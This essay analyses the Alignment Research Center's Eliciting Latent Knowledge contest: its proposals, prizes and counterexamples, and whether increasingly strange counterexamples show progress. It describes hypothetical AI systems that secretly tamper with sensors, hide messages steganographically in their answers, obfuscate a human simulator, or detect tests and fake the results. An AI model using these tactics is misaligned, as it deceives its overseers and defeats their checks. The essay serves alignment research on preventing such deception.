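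The simplest suggestion is to leave some sensors out of the predictor's training and show their readings to the people who label the data. Christiano worries that the human simulator would learn to predict those readings too, since a capable AI might notice the sensors or infer where people tend to put them. It would then answer as a person would after seeing all the readings. Another version trains the model to predict what any sensor would show, given a description of it. But every sensor in the training data existed. Given a description of one that does not exist, a well-informed predictor might infer only that someone had typed an odd description into the dataset.

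Even readings from every possible sensor might not be enough. Christiano imagines an AI that has secretly built many tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk. A builder could reply that the AI has to construct the machines first, and that a small enough sensor would catch them before they were ready. Under the rules, though, the builder has to show that the AI could not build them secretly. In Christiano's more realistic version, the AI searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. The correct prediction for a hypothetical sensor might then be the tampered reading.

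After an AI has acted, people could also run experiments, perhaps designed by a second AI. These fail if the first AI has already corrupted the instruments that carry out the experiment or record its result. An AI asked to reveal tampering might also propose an experiment that does the tampering itself, which would produce alarming evidence even if nothing was wrong beforehand.

A builder might therefore count the steps needed to produce such evidence, hoping that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. Christiano supposes that tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps needs only 10 to undo, so it stands out. But an attempt of 3,100 steps needs 300 to undo, more than the simple attempt takes from scratch, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault could look the safest. Christiano's own example has 1,100 steps of tampering,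 which by his formula take only 100 to undo, but the argument works for longer attempts.

The other hope was to catch covert tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. An AI that can make a camera show a diamond could presumably make it show something physically impossible by almost the same steps. Christiano's counterexample is an AI that first commits to a hash, a short fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions. It installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions do not match the hash. Changing any one action then prevents the tampering, so no slight variation of the plan produces visible tampering. In his more realistic version, the AI has to prepare for chaotic surroundings, where a change at step 17 can alter what is feasible at step 140.

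The egg and the hash are among the strangest examples in the exchange, but they were used against some of the simplest proposals, and in both cases a more ordinary example makes much the same point. A breaker may choose an exotic example because it is the quickest way to show that a proposal can fail, even when it could also fail in ordinary ways.

ARC gave retroactive prizes for existing proposals to David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). Later entries also had to handle the counterexamples to those proposals.

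### The awards

The first round covered proposals received before 14 January. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on the board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the top prize of $50,000. That prize also required an idea that was new to ARC, so the lack of a winner does not mean that every proposal was easy to break. ARC wrote that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the submissions would converge.

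ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls in awarding prizes and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### Answers that carry hidden messages

One line of proposals, repaired several times, shows how the rule works. A hacked camera can make a theft look the same as a safe diamond, and only the direct translator's answers will differ in the two cases. A builder might therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

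The breaker replies with a reporter that randomises. It works out which scenarios a person would consider compatible with the footage, and how likely each would seem. It then picks one, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. If a person would put the chance of tampering at 30 per cent, this reporter mentions tampering about 30 per cent of the time, whatever happened. Randomising adds little complexity or computation to the human simulator. In cases where plain simulation is much simpler and faster than translating, the randomising reporter is therefore still simpler and faster. ARC had already assumed such cases, and it gave the best of these proposals only an honourable mention.

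The builder next proposes rewarding the reporter for *useful* information. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. The reporter scores well if its answers help. This is most promising when the second AI has limited computing power. The randomising reporter's answers may in principle contain information about the activations, but recovering it could take far too much computation for the second AI.

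In a prize-winning entry by Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, the predictor can forecast the second half of the video only by asking the reporter questions. In the training situations that require more understanding than people have, a predictor that questions a human simulator should forecast worse than one that questions a direct translator, because the simulator loses more of the model's knowledge.

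Both designs are open to *steganography*, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking content. A reporter can convey a lot of information through its choice of wording without changing what its answers mean. It can also answer arbitrarily wherever people are unsure. Ten freely chosen yes-or-no answers carry ten bits, which is more than ten true answers carry if any of those are predictable from the others. The Alignment Research Center considered such channels essentially always available. It did not count their availability as a substantive new assumption, so a proposal that failed because of them received an honourable mention at most.

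Entrants tried to close the channels by stripping out variations in wording or restricting the reporter to questions with few possible answers. They also added consistency checks so that the reporter could not make up each answer independently. Krakovna and her co-authors proposed penalising long or high-entropy answers, along with questions and answers that do not look human. In reply to a comment, they said that an entropy penalty would discourage simple steganography but would not deal with the general case.

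In the general case, the reporter encodes its message by choosing an entire possible world that is consistent and looks plausible to a person. ARC's simplest example is a message hidden in claims about the dark side of the moon, which have no bearing on any other answer. A builder can fix this example by asking only relevant questions. But if tampering is possible, the footage always leaves some relevant details open, including whether tampering is taking place.

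ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this with a practical amount of computation. It imagined cases in which a reporter could, called this a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and awarded prizes. Footage naturally leaves some details open, but it is doubtful whether a reporter can find a consistent world that carries the right message without a prohibitively long search. ARC did not give a general method for doing so.

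### Small changes in the world

Marks's proposal, which won $20,000, used a different contrast between the reporters. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in its place. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then says on the tenth that the diamond is safe. A builder could penalise a reporter for changing its answers a lot when the world has changed only a little.

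The obvious way to define a small change is as a small change in the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the counterexample of a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so the direct translator's answers change abruptly while a human simulator's may change more smoothly. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation might not help. A slight change in a ball's momentum can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later, so even a representation that describes the present smoothly can describe the future discontinuously. ARC had found no definition that avoided the problem.

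This counterexample defeated one of the highest-paid proposals with one of the plainest assumptions. It needed a new fact about the test case, but a predictor that stores knowledge in sentences is no stranger than one that uses a tidy Bayes net. The contest rule concerned whether an assumption was new, not whether it was improbable.

### Showing the reporter less

Other entrants tried to limit the information available to the reporter. One approach lets the reporter choose which activations to read and penalises it for reading many. This fails if human belief can be determined from fewer activations than the truth can. A variant penalises the reporter if another model can reconstruct the footage from the same activations, and it fails in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center said that these counterexamples were not technically the same as its earlier one, in which human belief is settled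 before the truth, but that they had "identical structure". It was unsure whether to give prizes for proposals that failed this way, but most included other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample.

If the builder instead restricts the reporter to a small fixed set of activations for each question, the breaker needs a predictor with no fixed place for each kind of fact. For example, the predictor might keep a running list of claims in an internal language and store each one wherever there is room. The reporter then could not find the relevant claims. If the builder lets it search the list, the previous counterexample applies again.

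The builder could also train many reporters on different random subsets of the activations, in the hope that some subsets permit translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations. Suppose that translation needs 10,000 particular activations and simulation needs 10, and that the builder keeps each activation independently with the same probability. For even a one-in-a-million chance of keeping all 10,000, that probability must be so high that all 10 are kept about 98.6 per cent of the time. Nearly every subset that permits translation therefore also permits simulation. This objection assumes little beyond ARC's earlier assumption that translation depends on a constant fraction of a very large net.

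A compressor could rewrite the predictor's state in a shorter form instead of selecting activations. The short version has to contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the footage or work out in detail what a person would believe. The builder hopes honest answers are still possible from what remains.

The breaker's compressor first runs the human simulator. It works out how probable each combination of answers would seem to a person, then gives likely combinations short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The result contains only answers to the chosen questions, including all the human errors. It is shorter than any version that would support direct translation because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

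Computing it is difficult. The naive method lists every possible world, and just 50 yes-or-no questions have about 10^15 combinations of answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not know whether the counterexample was computationally feasible, and said the proposal did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. Approximations that take little compute exist in some settings, but ARC called assuming one here a "further pessimistic assumption". In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something closer to human imitation in others. A reporter that mixed the two would not be honest, but this is a much weaker objection than showing that training would choose human imitation alone.

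### Editing the predictor

Abram Demski won a prize for a strategy that tests the reporter by changing the predictor's mind:

1. A person questions the reporter about some situation, then asks what would follow if one answer had been different.
2. The training procedure makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that produces the different answer.
3. It recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on the changed part.
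4. The reporter answers further questions, and the person judges whether the answers make sense together.

If the reporter is a direct translator, the edit should change the predictor's beliefs about the diamond, and sensible consequences should follow. Making the edit is easiest when each answer depends on a fixed set of variables. The sentence-storing predictor has no such set, so the procedure may be unable to identify what to edit.

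The breaker can then propose a reporter that detects the test by monitoring a signal, one small part of the predictor's computation. While the signal is normal, the reporter answers as a human simulator. If someone has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the imagined situation and answers as a person who had seen the footage would when reasoning about that situation. Changing the signal takes a smaller edit than changing a real belief about the diamond, so the procedure changes the signal, and the reporter's answers pass every test.

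Most of the contrivance here is in the reporter, which resembles the earlier bad reporter that checked which predictor it was attached to before answering. ARC justified such reporters by its rule of assuming that training produces whatever scores best. The builder would therefore have to argue that training is unlikely to find this one, which nobody had shown to be true or false.

### A sequence of reporters

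Another strategy trains a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each. It penalises only the difference in complexity between one reporter and the next. For the simplest predictor, translating may be simpler than simulating a person, so the first reporter would be honest. If each update to the translator adds less complexity than switching to simulation would, the penalty never favours switching, even if the updates eventually add up to far more complexity than a switch. The Alignment Research Center compared this to the common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small changes.

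The breaker assumes there are separate ways of predicting the world, with nothing in between. In the Game of Life, one predictor might model moving objects and another might model cells. A predictor can shift smoothly from one to the other by averaging their forecasts and gradually giving more weight to the cell-based one. But as soon as that forecast has any weight, the direct translator needs a whole new part to interpret the cells. If that part is more complex than a human simulator, training adds the simulator instead. The resulting reporter may be honest about what the predictor infers from objects but unreliable about what it infers from cells.

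A builder can object that the predictor might learn to translate between objects and cells for its own purposes, and that the reporter could then use this translation. ARC responded by further assuming that the predictor improves its forecasts more by refining the new method than by learning to translate. It thought this was easy to assume in a setting where translation is already more complex than either way of predicting.

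ARC also described a strategy in which the predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms. The reporter translates the predictor's state into human concepts, the other AI draws conclusions, and the reporter translates them back. A human simulator would gain nothing from this, because it has already done the same reasoning to produce its answer. But the reporter could get useful work out of the other AI by describing a fictional room where events depend on the output of a computer. To predict those events, the other AI has to run the computer's program, which could be any calculation the predictor needs. The breaker assumes that the other AI can spend much of its effort on such a calculation, in which case the reporter's description of the world has almost nothing to do with what is really happening.

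### Counterexamples that ARC could reuse

Many proposals never got as far as a new assumption. Some tried to detect the human simulator by looking for a model of people inside the reporter. For instance, a builder can train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalise the reporter if the prediction succeeds. The breaker replies with an *obfuscated* human simulator, rewritten to give the same answers but with inner workings that are useless for anything else. The Alignment Research Center pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for scrambling programs that experts widely consider possible, and added that simpler scrambling would be enough. Obfuscation also defeated two other proposals, which penalised reporters that someone could easily adapt to work with many predictors.

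ARC's existing assumptions already left room for obfuscation. If *S* is the complexity of the human simulator, *D* that of the direct translator and *c* that of the disguise, the disguised simulator is still simpler than the direct translator whenever *S* + *c* < *D*. ARC lets the breaker make the gap between *D* and *S* as large as necessary, so the breaker can use any disguise whose complexity does not grow with the predictor. The same argument applies to running time.

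This helps explain which proposals won. A large gap alone does not defeat compression or the tougher checks against hidden messages, because they might make cheating impossibly slow. The continuity penalty does not measure complexity or running time.

Several less developed ideas fell to the same assumptions:

- Builders could train on the judgements of ever more careful evaluators and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in training, who still misses some tampering.
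- Hiding parts of the input might make simulating a person harder. But a modified simulator can give the best answer under uncertainty, and still be much simpler and faster than a translator.
- A builder could reward answers that help a person predict the video. The human simulator has already seen the predicted video and chooses its explanation to fit, so its answers may help more than the truth would. Charging it for computing the video leads back to cases in which the predictor can recognise successful tampering before it knows the truth.
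- Requiring several reporters to agree helps only if some of them are already honest, and simulators may agree with one another just as well.

ARC responded to proposals to use AI assistants or better sensors by referring to the 2021 report and Christiano's post. It objected on practical grounds to training in a realistic simulation where people know the truth, because it thought building a wide enough range of simulations would be prohibitively difficult and feared that a reporter trained there might not stay honest in the real world.

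### New assumptions and old ones

The table groups the ten main families of proposals by what ARC needed to break them. For hidden messages, compression and the sequence of reporters, ARC explicitly said it was making a further assumption. The other entries marked "new" are inferences from what the counterexamples require.

| Strategy | What breaks it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reward varied answers | A simulator that picks a possible world at random | Old |
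| Penalise reporters that help to predict people | An obfuscated human simulator | Old |
| Penalise reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors | An obfuscated reporter that checks its predictor | Old |
| Make the reporter useful to a second AI | Messages in details that the footage leaves open | New |
| Require continuous answers | A predictor whose representation changes in jumps | New |
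| Restrict which activations the reporter reads | Belief needs fewer activations than truth, or facts have no fixed place | Mixed |
| Compress the predictor's state | A cheap, near-optimal code for human beliefs | New |
| Edit the predictor through the reporter | A signal that tells the reporter how to fake the result | New |
| Train a sequence of reporters | Separate ways of predicting, with no useful bridge | New |
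| Use human-style reasoning as a subroutine | A fictional world that gets other calculations done | New |

Counterexamples to six of the ten families needed a new assumption, those to three used old assumptions, and one family was mixed. Of the seven less developed families, six had counterexamples that used old assumptions and one faced the practical objection about simulations. Across all 17 families, six needed a new assumption and nine needed only old ones. The Alignment Research Center estimated that the families it described covered about 90 per cent of submissions.

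Only 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes, and winners often had the same idea. ARC's list of successful proposals names 29 entries, including two by Karnofsky, who could not receive a prize. Of the 29, 16 were variants of one strategy, making the reporter useful to another AI. The same assumption about hidden messages could break all 16.

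## What it means to call a counterexample contrived

People may call a counterexample contrived for different reasons. It may require many assumptions, or describe a network that training is very unlikely to produce. It may take a long time to describe, or have taken great ingenuity to find. It may also depend on an unproved claim about computation. These properties often occur together, but in the ELK record they frequently don't, so whether the counterexamples grew more contrived depends on which property one means.

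Whether a counterexample is contrived also depends on which part of it one looks at. An obfuscated human simulator can be attached to an ordinary predictor, in which case only the reporter is odd, because its workings are scrambled so that nobody can find the model of a person inside. When the predictor models every atom in the room, the predictor is the odd part, and the reporter can be the plain human simulator from the first round.

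### Ambiguous and impossible cases

ARC's rules exclude ambiguous cases, but a case can be strange without being ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines inside Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because the machines altered the electric field in a neuron. People expect no explanation of such a choice beyond chance, so a reporter that attributes it to chance has not failed. In a second case, Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have recalled the answer. A reporter that says he learned it in school is plainly wrong. The technology is equally strange in both cases, but only the second could serve as a counterexample.

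An ordinary case can be too ambiguous to serve as a counterexample. Suppose an AI attributes flu to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. People have held theories of this kind, but Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the concept is too vague to make answers about it clearly right or wrong.

A builder can win the round by showing that a counterexample is impossible, but not by showing only that it is strange. In the example with layers of physics, the breaker can't add layers forever, but needs only enough to make translation more complex than simulating a person. It is uncertain whether physics has that many layers, so the example is doubtful but not impossible.

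### Counting assumptions

ARC in effect counted assumptions in its contest, because a winning strategy had to force the breaker to add something to the test case. But the count depends on how the assumptions are worded.

The complexity penalty fails if the predictor's net is very large. The penalty for fitting many predictors fails if the net is very large and also has a short description. Christiano and colleagues illustrate both cases with a predictor that models low-level physics. The single assumption that the predictor simulates atoms makes the net both very large and short to describe, leaving aside the information needed to specify the room's initial state. The breaker therefore added a requirement without having to find a stranger example, even though the second case sounds stranger than the first.

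How much an extra assumption lowers the probability of a case depends on the assumptions already made. If *A* and *B* are two assumptions, the probability that both hold is

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*).

If *A* and *B* each have a probability of one half, the probability of both can be anything from zero, if they exclude each other, to one half, if they always occur together. Counting them gives two in every case.

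The physics predictor also shows how assumptions can conflict. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues write that a mismatch in basic physics would be an unusually good candidate for a case where science does better than gradient descent, because people could track how the new structures implement the old ones. They add that suitable regularisation would probably pick out the translation fairly easily. But ARC's list also assumes that gradient descent can acquire some knowledge with fewer resources than science can, so the predictor that neatly combines two of the assumptions fits badly with this one. All the assumptions could still hold in the same world, since the predictor might know physics and also know other things that science cannot reach with the resources available, but such a world is less likely than the neat fit suggests.

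The count of new assumptions also depends on the order in which ARC considered predictors. The predictor that stores its knowledge in sentences, which defeated the continuity penalty, needed a new assumption only because ARC had not described one like it before. If ARC had started with sentences rather than a Bayes net, the same counterexample would have needed no new assumption. Obfuscation needed no new assumption, even though an obfuscated reporter is stranger than a predictor that uses sentences.

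### Likely predictors and short descriptions

What most people mean by "contrived" is closer to improbable: training on real data would be unlikely to produce such a network. Christiano seems to have been thinking of probability when he said he did not mind if the most plausible remaining failure became less and less plausible.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, but Christiano and colleagues rank them roughly. They think a clean mismatch in physics is unlikely, and they worry most about messy mismatches. In a messy predictor, heuristics about how to think may be mixed with beliefs about the world, or the system may predict directly from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. They also consider a predictor that works at a higher level than people do. It might make long-term forecasts using alien principles about memes and sociology, without reference to what any individual believes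 or wants. They find it plausible that AI systems will mostly use familiar concepts, but they think nobody knows enough to be confident of that.

Treating cases with longer descriptions as more contrived would nearly reverse this ranking. The Game of Life example needs three rules, a short catalogue of objects and some brief pseudocode. Almost its whole world fits on a page or two, but nobody expects a predictor of real rooms to work like that. A messy predictor might have no complete description much shorter than the network itself. By this measure, the kind of predictor that Christiano and colleagues fear most would be the most contrived.

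The two measures differ most clearly on the counterexample that breaks the penalty for fitting many predictors. This counterexample needs a predictor with a short description, which a messy predictor presumably lacks. The breaker therefore had to switch from the mismatch that ARC feared most to one that ARC thought unlikely. Measured by probability, the counterexample became stranger, even though its predictor became easier to describe.

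Improbable details occur in early rounds too. When a human operator supplies the labels, the bad reporter answers as such an operator would. If the AI then exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows, the reporter must treat the plan as if an operator had hit on it by accident and was as surprised as everyone else. Christiano and colleagues admit that, given realistic uncertainty, this is not the most likely explanation. They still think a reporter could plausibly generalise this way, because its training would never have included anything so improbable. They add that the best explanation may be worse, for instance that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is making the decisions.

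### Ingenuity and unproved claims

Ingenuity is the least useful measure of how contrived a counterexample is, because it depends on who is looking. A cryptographer might think of obfuscation at once, while someone else might take months. A trick also stops requiring ingenuity after its first use. Once the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had noticed that human belief may be settled before the truth is, it could break several contest proposals with the same idea. ARC said that some contest entries contained counterexamples it had not seen before, so its list at any moment depended partly on who had been searching.

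Some counterexamples depend on an unproved claim about what a program can do with limited computation. The counterexample to the consistency penalty assumes that a reporter needs less computation to doctor its answers than to translate. The one to the compression proposal assumes that a compressor can find a near-optimal code for what people would believe with little computation. The second case may be quite ordinary if such a code exists, but if no efficient code exists, the case contradicts itself and the builder wins, however many networks anyone trains. Counterexamples of this kind are contrived because they may not be counterexamples at all, rather than because they describe an improbable network.

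The strong form of obfuscation also relies on unproved claims, though widely believed ones. The early counterexample to AI-assisted science likewise assumes, without proof, that science sometimes needs far more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. This assumption is at least as hard to establish as some of the later conjectures, though many people would find it more natural.

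### Where the sequence grows stranger

The table compares seven cases. Where Christiano and colleagues do not say how likely a case is, the entry is a judgement based on what the case requires. The table omits ingenuity because there is no good way to assess it.

| Case | New assumption when ARC used it? | Likely in a real network? | Complete description | Unproved claim about computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
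| Predictor knows facts that people lack | Yes | Yes, if it is more capable than people | Short | No |
| Messy predictor without human concepts | Yes | The case that ARC fears most | Very long | No |
| Predictor that models low-level physics | Yes, in two separate rounds | Unlikely | Short, apart from how the room starts out | No |
| Reporter that doctors its answers | Yes | Unclear | Long | Yes |
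| Obfuscated human simulator | No | Ordinary predictor, odd reporter | Moderate | Yes, but widely believed |
| Predictor that stores sentences | Yes | Fairly plausible | Short | No |
| Cheap code for human beliefs | Yes | Unclear | Moderate | Yes |

The counterexamples in the 2021 report become more contrived if we measure this by the number of assumptions, since ARC kept every earlier assumption and added more. A cumulative list never gets shorter, so the number could not have fallen. For the same reason, the probability that all the assumptions hold at once can only fall or stay the same.

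That probability is often not the relevant one for a particular break. A predictor that stores sentences can defeat the continuity penalty without being enormous, having a short description or settling human belief before the truth. Even in the contest, the breaker could use a single new fact to defeat an entry that had survived all the earlier cases. Judged one at a time, the breaks do not grow steadily less likely. They go from superhuman knowledge, which is quite likely, to an enormous predictor with a short description, which is much less likely, and then, in the contest, to a predictor that stores sentences, which is fairly plausible again.

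Length of description gives a mixed result even within the 2021 report. The reporters become more elaborate, from one that repeats what a person would say to one that looks for suspicious correlations and adjusts its answers to hide them, but the predictors do not, and in one round the breaker specifically needs a simpler one. Reliance on unproved computation also varies. The break of AI-assisted science relies on it, the basic argument against the complexity penalty does not, and it becomes important again for speed, consistency, hidden messages and compression. If there is a trend, it is that the later breaks tend to depend more on what a reporter could compute with little computation than on what a predictor might be like.

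### What ARC says about weird cases

ARC openly accepts strange counterexamples. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues compare their approach with the "methodology of foreseeable difficulties", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out in 2015. Yudkowsky also looks for problems in advance, by asking what would go wrong with a proposal in a sufficiently advanced AI. Christiano and colleagues say they are more open than he is to "weird" counterexamples, meaning ones that seem plausible but unlikely. They are also more interested in the daily process of producing research than in the philosophy behind it, and they don't claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method.

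"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares the builder–breaker game to proof in theoretical fields and experiment in empirical ones, which helps explain why it allows improbable cases. A mathematician who finds an exception to a conjecture gives up the conjecture, however rarely the exception comes up. But a researcher expects to meet a foreseeable difficulty, so a critic who raises an unlikely one has more to explain.

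But ARC excludes some counterexamples, including the reporter that outputs "banana" in 2022. By most of the measures, this is one of the least contrived examples in the record. It fits in a sentence, works with any predictor, uses no unproved mathematics and takes almost no ingenuity to invent. ARC excludes it because training with realistic regularisation would be very unlikely to produce it. Christiano and colleagues point out that no training strategy has any hope of generalising without some regularisation, or some assumption about which models gradient descent tends to find.

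ARC does use probability as a test, but applies it much more strictly to the reporter than to the predictor, even though gradient descent produces both. One reason is that the builder designs the reporter's training and can add whatever penalties seem useful. The builder has less freedom to control what the predictor learns, because the predictor has to forecast as well as an ordinary one with little extra computation.

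The strictness also has an exception. ARC seems to allow an odd feature in a reporter when the training objective favours it. One of ARC's bad reporters checks a detail of the predictor and gives a nonsense answer if the detail is wrong. This resembles saying "banana" in 2022, but the check lowers a penalty that the builder has imposed, while saying "banana" brings no benefit in training. The check is therefore not arbitrary in the way that "banana" is, though a builder could still object that gradient descent might never find it.

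ARC also defends unrealistic cases on the grounds that a method that fails in a simple case will probably fail in messier ones. Nothing about inference in a Bayes net forces a reporter to be dishonest, so if training produces a dishonest one there, the training strategy is probably at fault. An earlier draft of the 2021 report covered a much broader range of cases, and as far as Christiano and colleagues could tell, none of them changed the situation qualitatively.

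The defence that simple failures predict messy ones is convincing for many of the breaks, but it depends on which feature of the simple case causes the failure. A messy predictor can certainly be very large and have latent knowledge that people lack. Its representation may well change in jumps, and it may have no fixed place for each fact. Failures that rely on these features should carry over. But mess is likely to destroy a short description, so the defence is weak for the break that requires an enormous predictor to have a very short one. If a strategy fails only in that case, the failure tells us little about how it would do with a typical neural network.

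### How strangeness depends on scale

Some assumptions also become less strange as models grow. For example, "the predictor is very large" means that the predictor has passed the size at which translating its beliefs becomes more complex, or takes more computation, than simulating a person. The predictor does not have to be a special kind of network to meet this condition.

Christiano and colleagues give a caricature in which mess raises the size at which a method fails from 10^9 parameters to 10^12, because most of a messy network's parameters do not belong to a single model of the world in which the predictor does inference. Suppose that the complexity of translation is proportional to the number of parameters that do belong to one. If the method fails at *n* such parameters, it fails at a total size of *n*/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of the network they make up. The figures in the caricature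 correspond to *f* = 1/1,000 and are not a forecast of when a method will fail. Mess delays the failure without preventing it, so a counterexample that looks exotic for one generation of models could describe a later one quite well.

A model can grow without crossing the threshold. By this stage the human simulator uses everything that AI assistants can teach people within the budget, and the budget rises with the computation that developers spend on the predictor, so human understanding may grow too. The assumption holds only if the complexity of translation grows faster than the complexity of the simulator.

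There is also a predictor size below which the cheat against consistency checks takes more computation than honest reporting. Suppose again that cheating takes about 2 × 10^6 × *N*, where *N* is the size of the human net, and that an honest reporter reads 1 per cent of a predictor of size *M*. Cheating takes less computation only if *M*/100 is more than 2 × 10^6 × *N*, so the predictor must be over two hundred million times the size of the human net. If the predictor were only a million times as large, cheating would take two hundred times as much computation as honesty.

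Scale does not make every assumption more natural. Adding separate parameters makes a predictor's description longer, so its net can grow without a longer description only by reusing the same parameters. Developers could therefore build ever larger models without coming any closer to the enormous predictor with a short description. Building larger models also does not settle whether an efficient code for human beliefs exists. As for messy predictors, Christiano and colleagues think models may become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities, but they do not claim to know.

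Some of the odd reporters may also become less odd as models become more capable. One example is the reporter that watches for signs of a test. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently powerful model would probably know whether an input could have appeared in its training data. If it reasons about how to get a low loss, they think it quite possible that it will behave badly on inputs that could not have appeared there. Such a model could work out from what it already knew that it was not being trained, so it would not need the special rule for detecting tests that makes this reporter seem artificial when pictured as a fixed function.

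## The case that stranger counterexamples show progress

In 2021 ARC claimed to have made progress, even though none of its strategies worked in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their penalties at least made the bad reporter's task harder and would "narrow the set of situations" in which training favors it over the direct translator. Besides these effects, someone who holds the progress reading counts the oddness of the later counterexamples as evidence, because a breaker who could still find an ordinary counterexample would presumably have used it.

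### What ARC expected

At first, Christiano and colleagues thought the "hard core" of ELK was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure that ELK contained a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical difficulties with particular approaches. If it did, they thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly, and that finding one would also be major progress. They expected rapid incremental progress, and thought that if they did get stuck, the state of the problem would look very different by then.

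The last of these claims is weak, because a researcher who gets stuck after ten more failed patches is also in a very different state. The claim about technical difficulties is more substantial, but the breaks have much in common. In most of them, working out what a person would believe takes less of some resource than working out the truth. The resource is description length in one round, running time in another, and the number of variables read in a third. This might be the fundamental difficulty, or only the form any failure takes when a reporter imitates people.

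Christiano gave odds of perhaps 50 per cent that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. He and his colleagues noted that they disagreed about these numbers. They sound more hopeful in their introduction, where they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. But that was an easier target, because a clear sense of why the problem is hard would also have counted.

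The 50 per cent does not measure what the rounds of proposals and counterexamples had achieved. His earlier guess of 25 to 50 per cent was for an alignment strategy in general, a broader goal than ELK, so a figure at the top of that range does not show that he had become more hopeful. *My research methodology* gives his reasons for the earlier figure. Ten years before, he would have put it much lower. Since then he had come to think that AI assistants could help people make judgements beyond their own abilities, and that imitative generalisation might overcome the main remaining limit on such help. He conceded that much of this progress was rediscovering what other people already knew.

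He also thought that problems in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear understanding of why there isn't one, and that worst-case alignment resembles those problems more than messy, practical alignment does. None of these reasons depends on counterexamples becoming stranger. He admitted, though, that the problem statement was very imprecise, and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns.

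### The argument in four steps

Someone who does think the strangeness is evidence could argue as follows:

1. Later breaks needed more assumptions about the predictor than earlier ones.
2. If a break needs more assumptions, the strategy fails for fewer predictors. In other words, it has a smaller *failure set*, the set of all possible predictors for which the strategy would learn a bad reporter.
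3. These reductions accumulate, so each patched strategy has a smaller failure set than the one before.
4. As the failure set shrinks, researchers get nearer to a solution.

"Nearer to a solution" could mean three things. Researchers might be closer to a strategy that works in the worst case, which requires an empty failure set. They might have made AI safer in practice by lowering the probability that a predictor someone actually trains falls in the failure set. Or they might understand the problem better, so that they know what a solution has to handle and can tell sooner whether a new idea will fail. A patch that halves the chance of failure in real systems makes AI safer, even though the patched strategy still fails the worst-case standard. Researchers might also learn a good deal from removing a failure that no real system would exhibit, though this does nothing for safety.

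The claim about assumptions is fairly easy to accept. ARC's list of assumptions grew with every round, and Christiano's account of his earlier work follows a similar pattern. *My research methodology* describes three proposals. One is in effect the SmartVault without a reporter, which fails if the AI finds a plan that hacks the cameras. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually.

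Another proposal adds AI assistants that help people evaluate plans. It fails if the AI learned its model of the world through a search too large to divide into parts that the assistants can handle. People must then either do without the model and fall behind developers who use it, or trust it and again risk being fooled by hacked cameras. Christiano's counterexample to the last proposal, imitative generalisation, was a story about an AI that simulates atoms, which he called "even more exotic" than the others. He attributed some of the strangeness to detail, since stories tend to feel odder as they become more concrete.

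Individual counterexamples do not always get stranger over time, as the predictor that stores sentences showed. Even if the later ones did need more assumptions, they would show progress only if that meant failures had become rarer.

### Strange examples of common things

Let *F* be the set of predictors on which some strategy fails, and let *A* be the set of predictors that satisfy every assumption in the breaker's counterexample. If the counterexample works for every predictor in *A*, then *A* lies inside *F*. Adding an assumption can shrink *A*, but it gives no information about the rest of *F*, because the strategy may also fail without the breaker's assumptions. To conclude that *F* has shrunk, one also needs the premise that the breaker assumed no more than the failure required.

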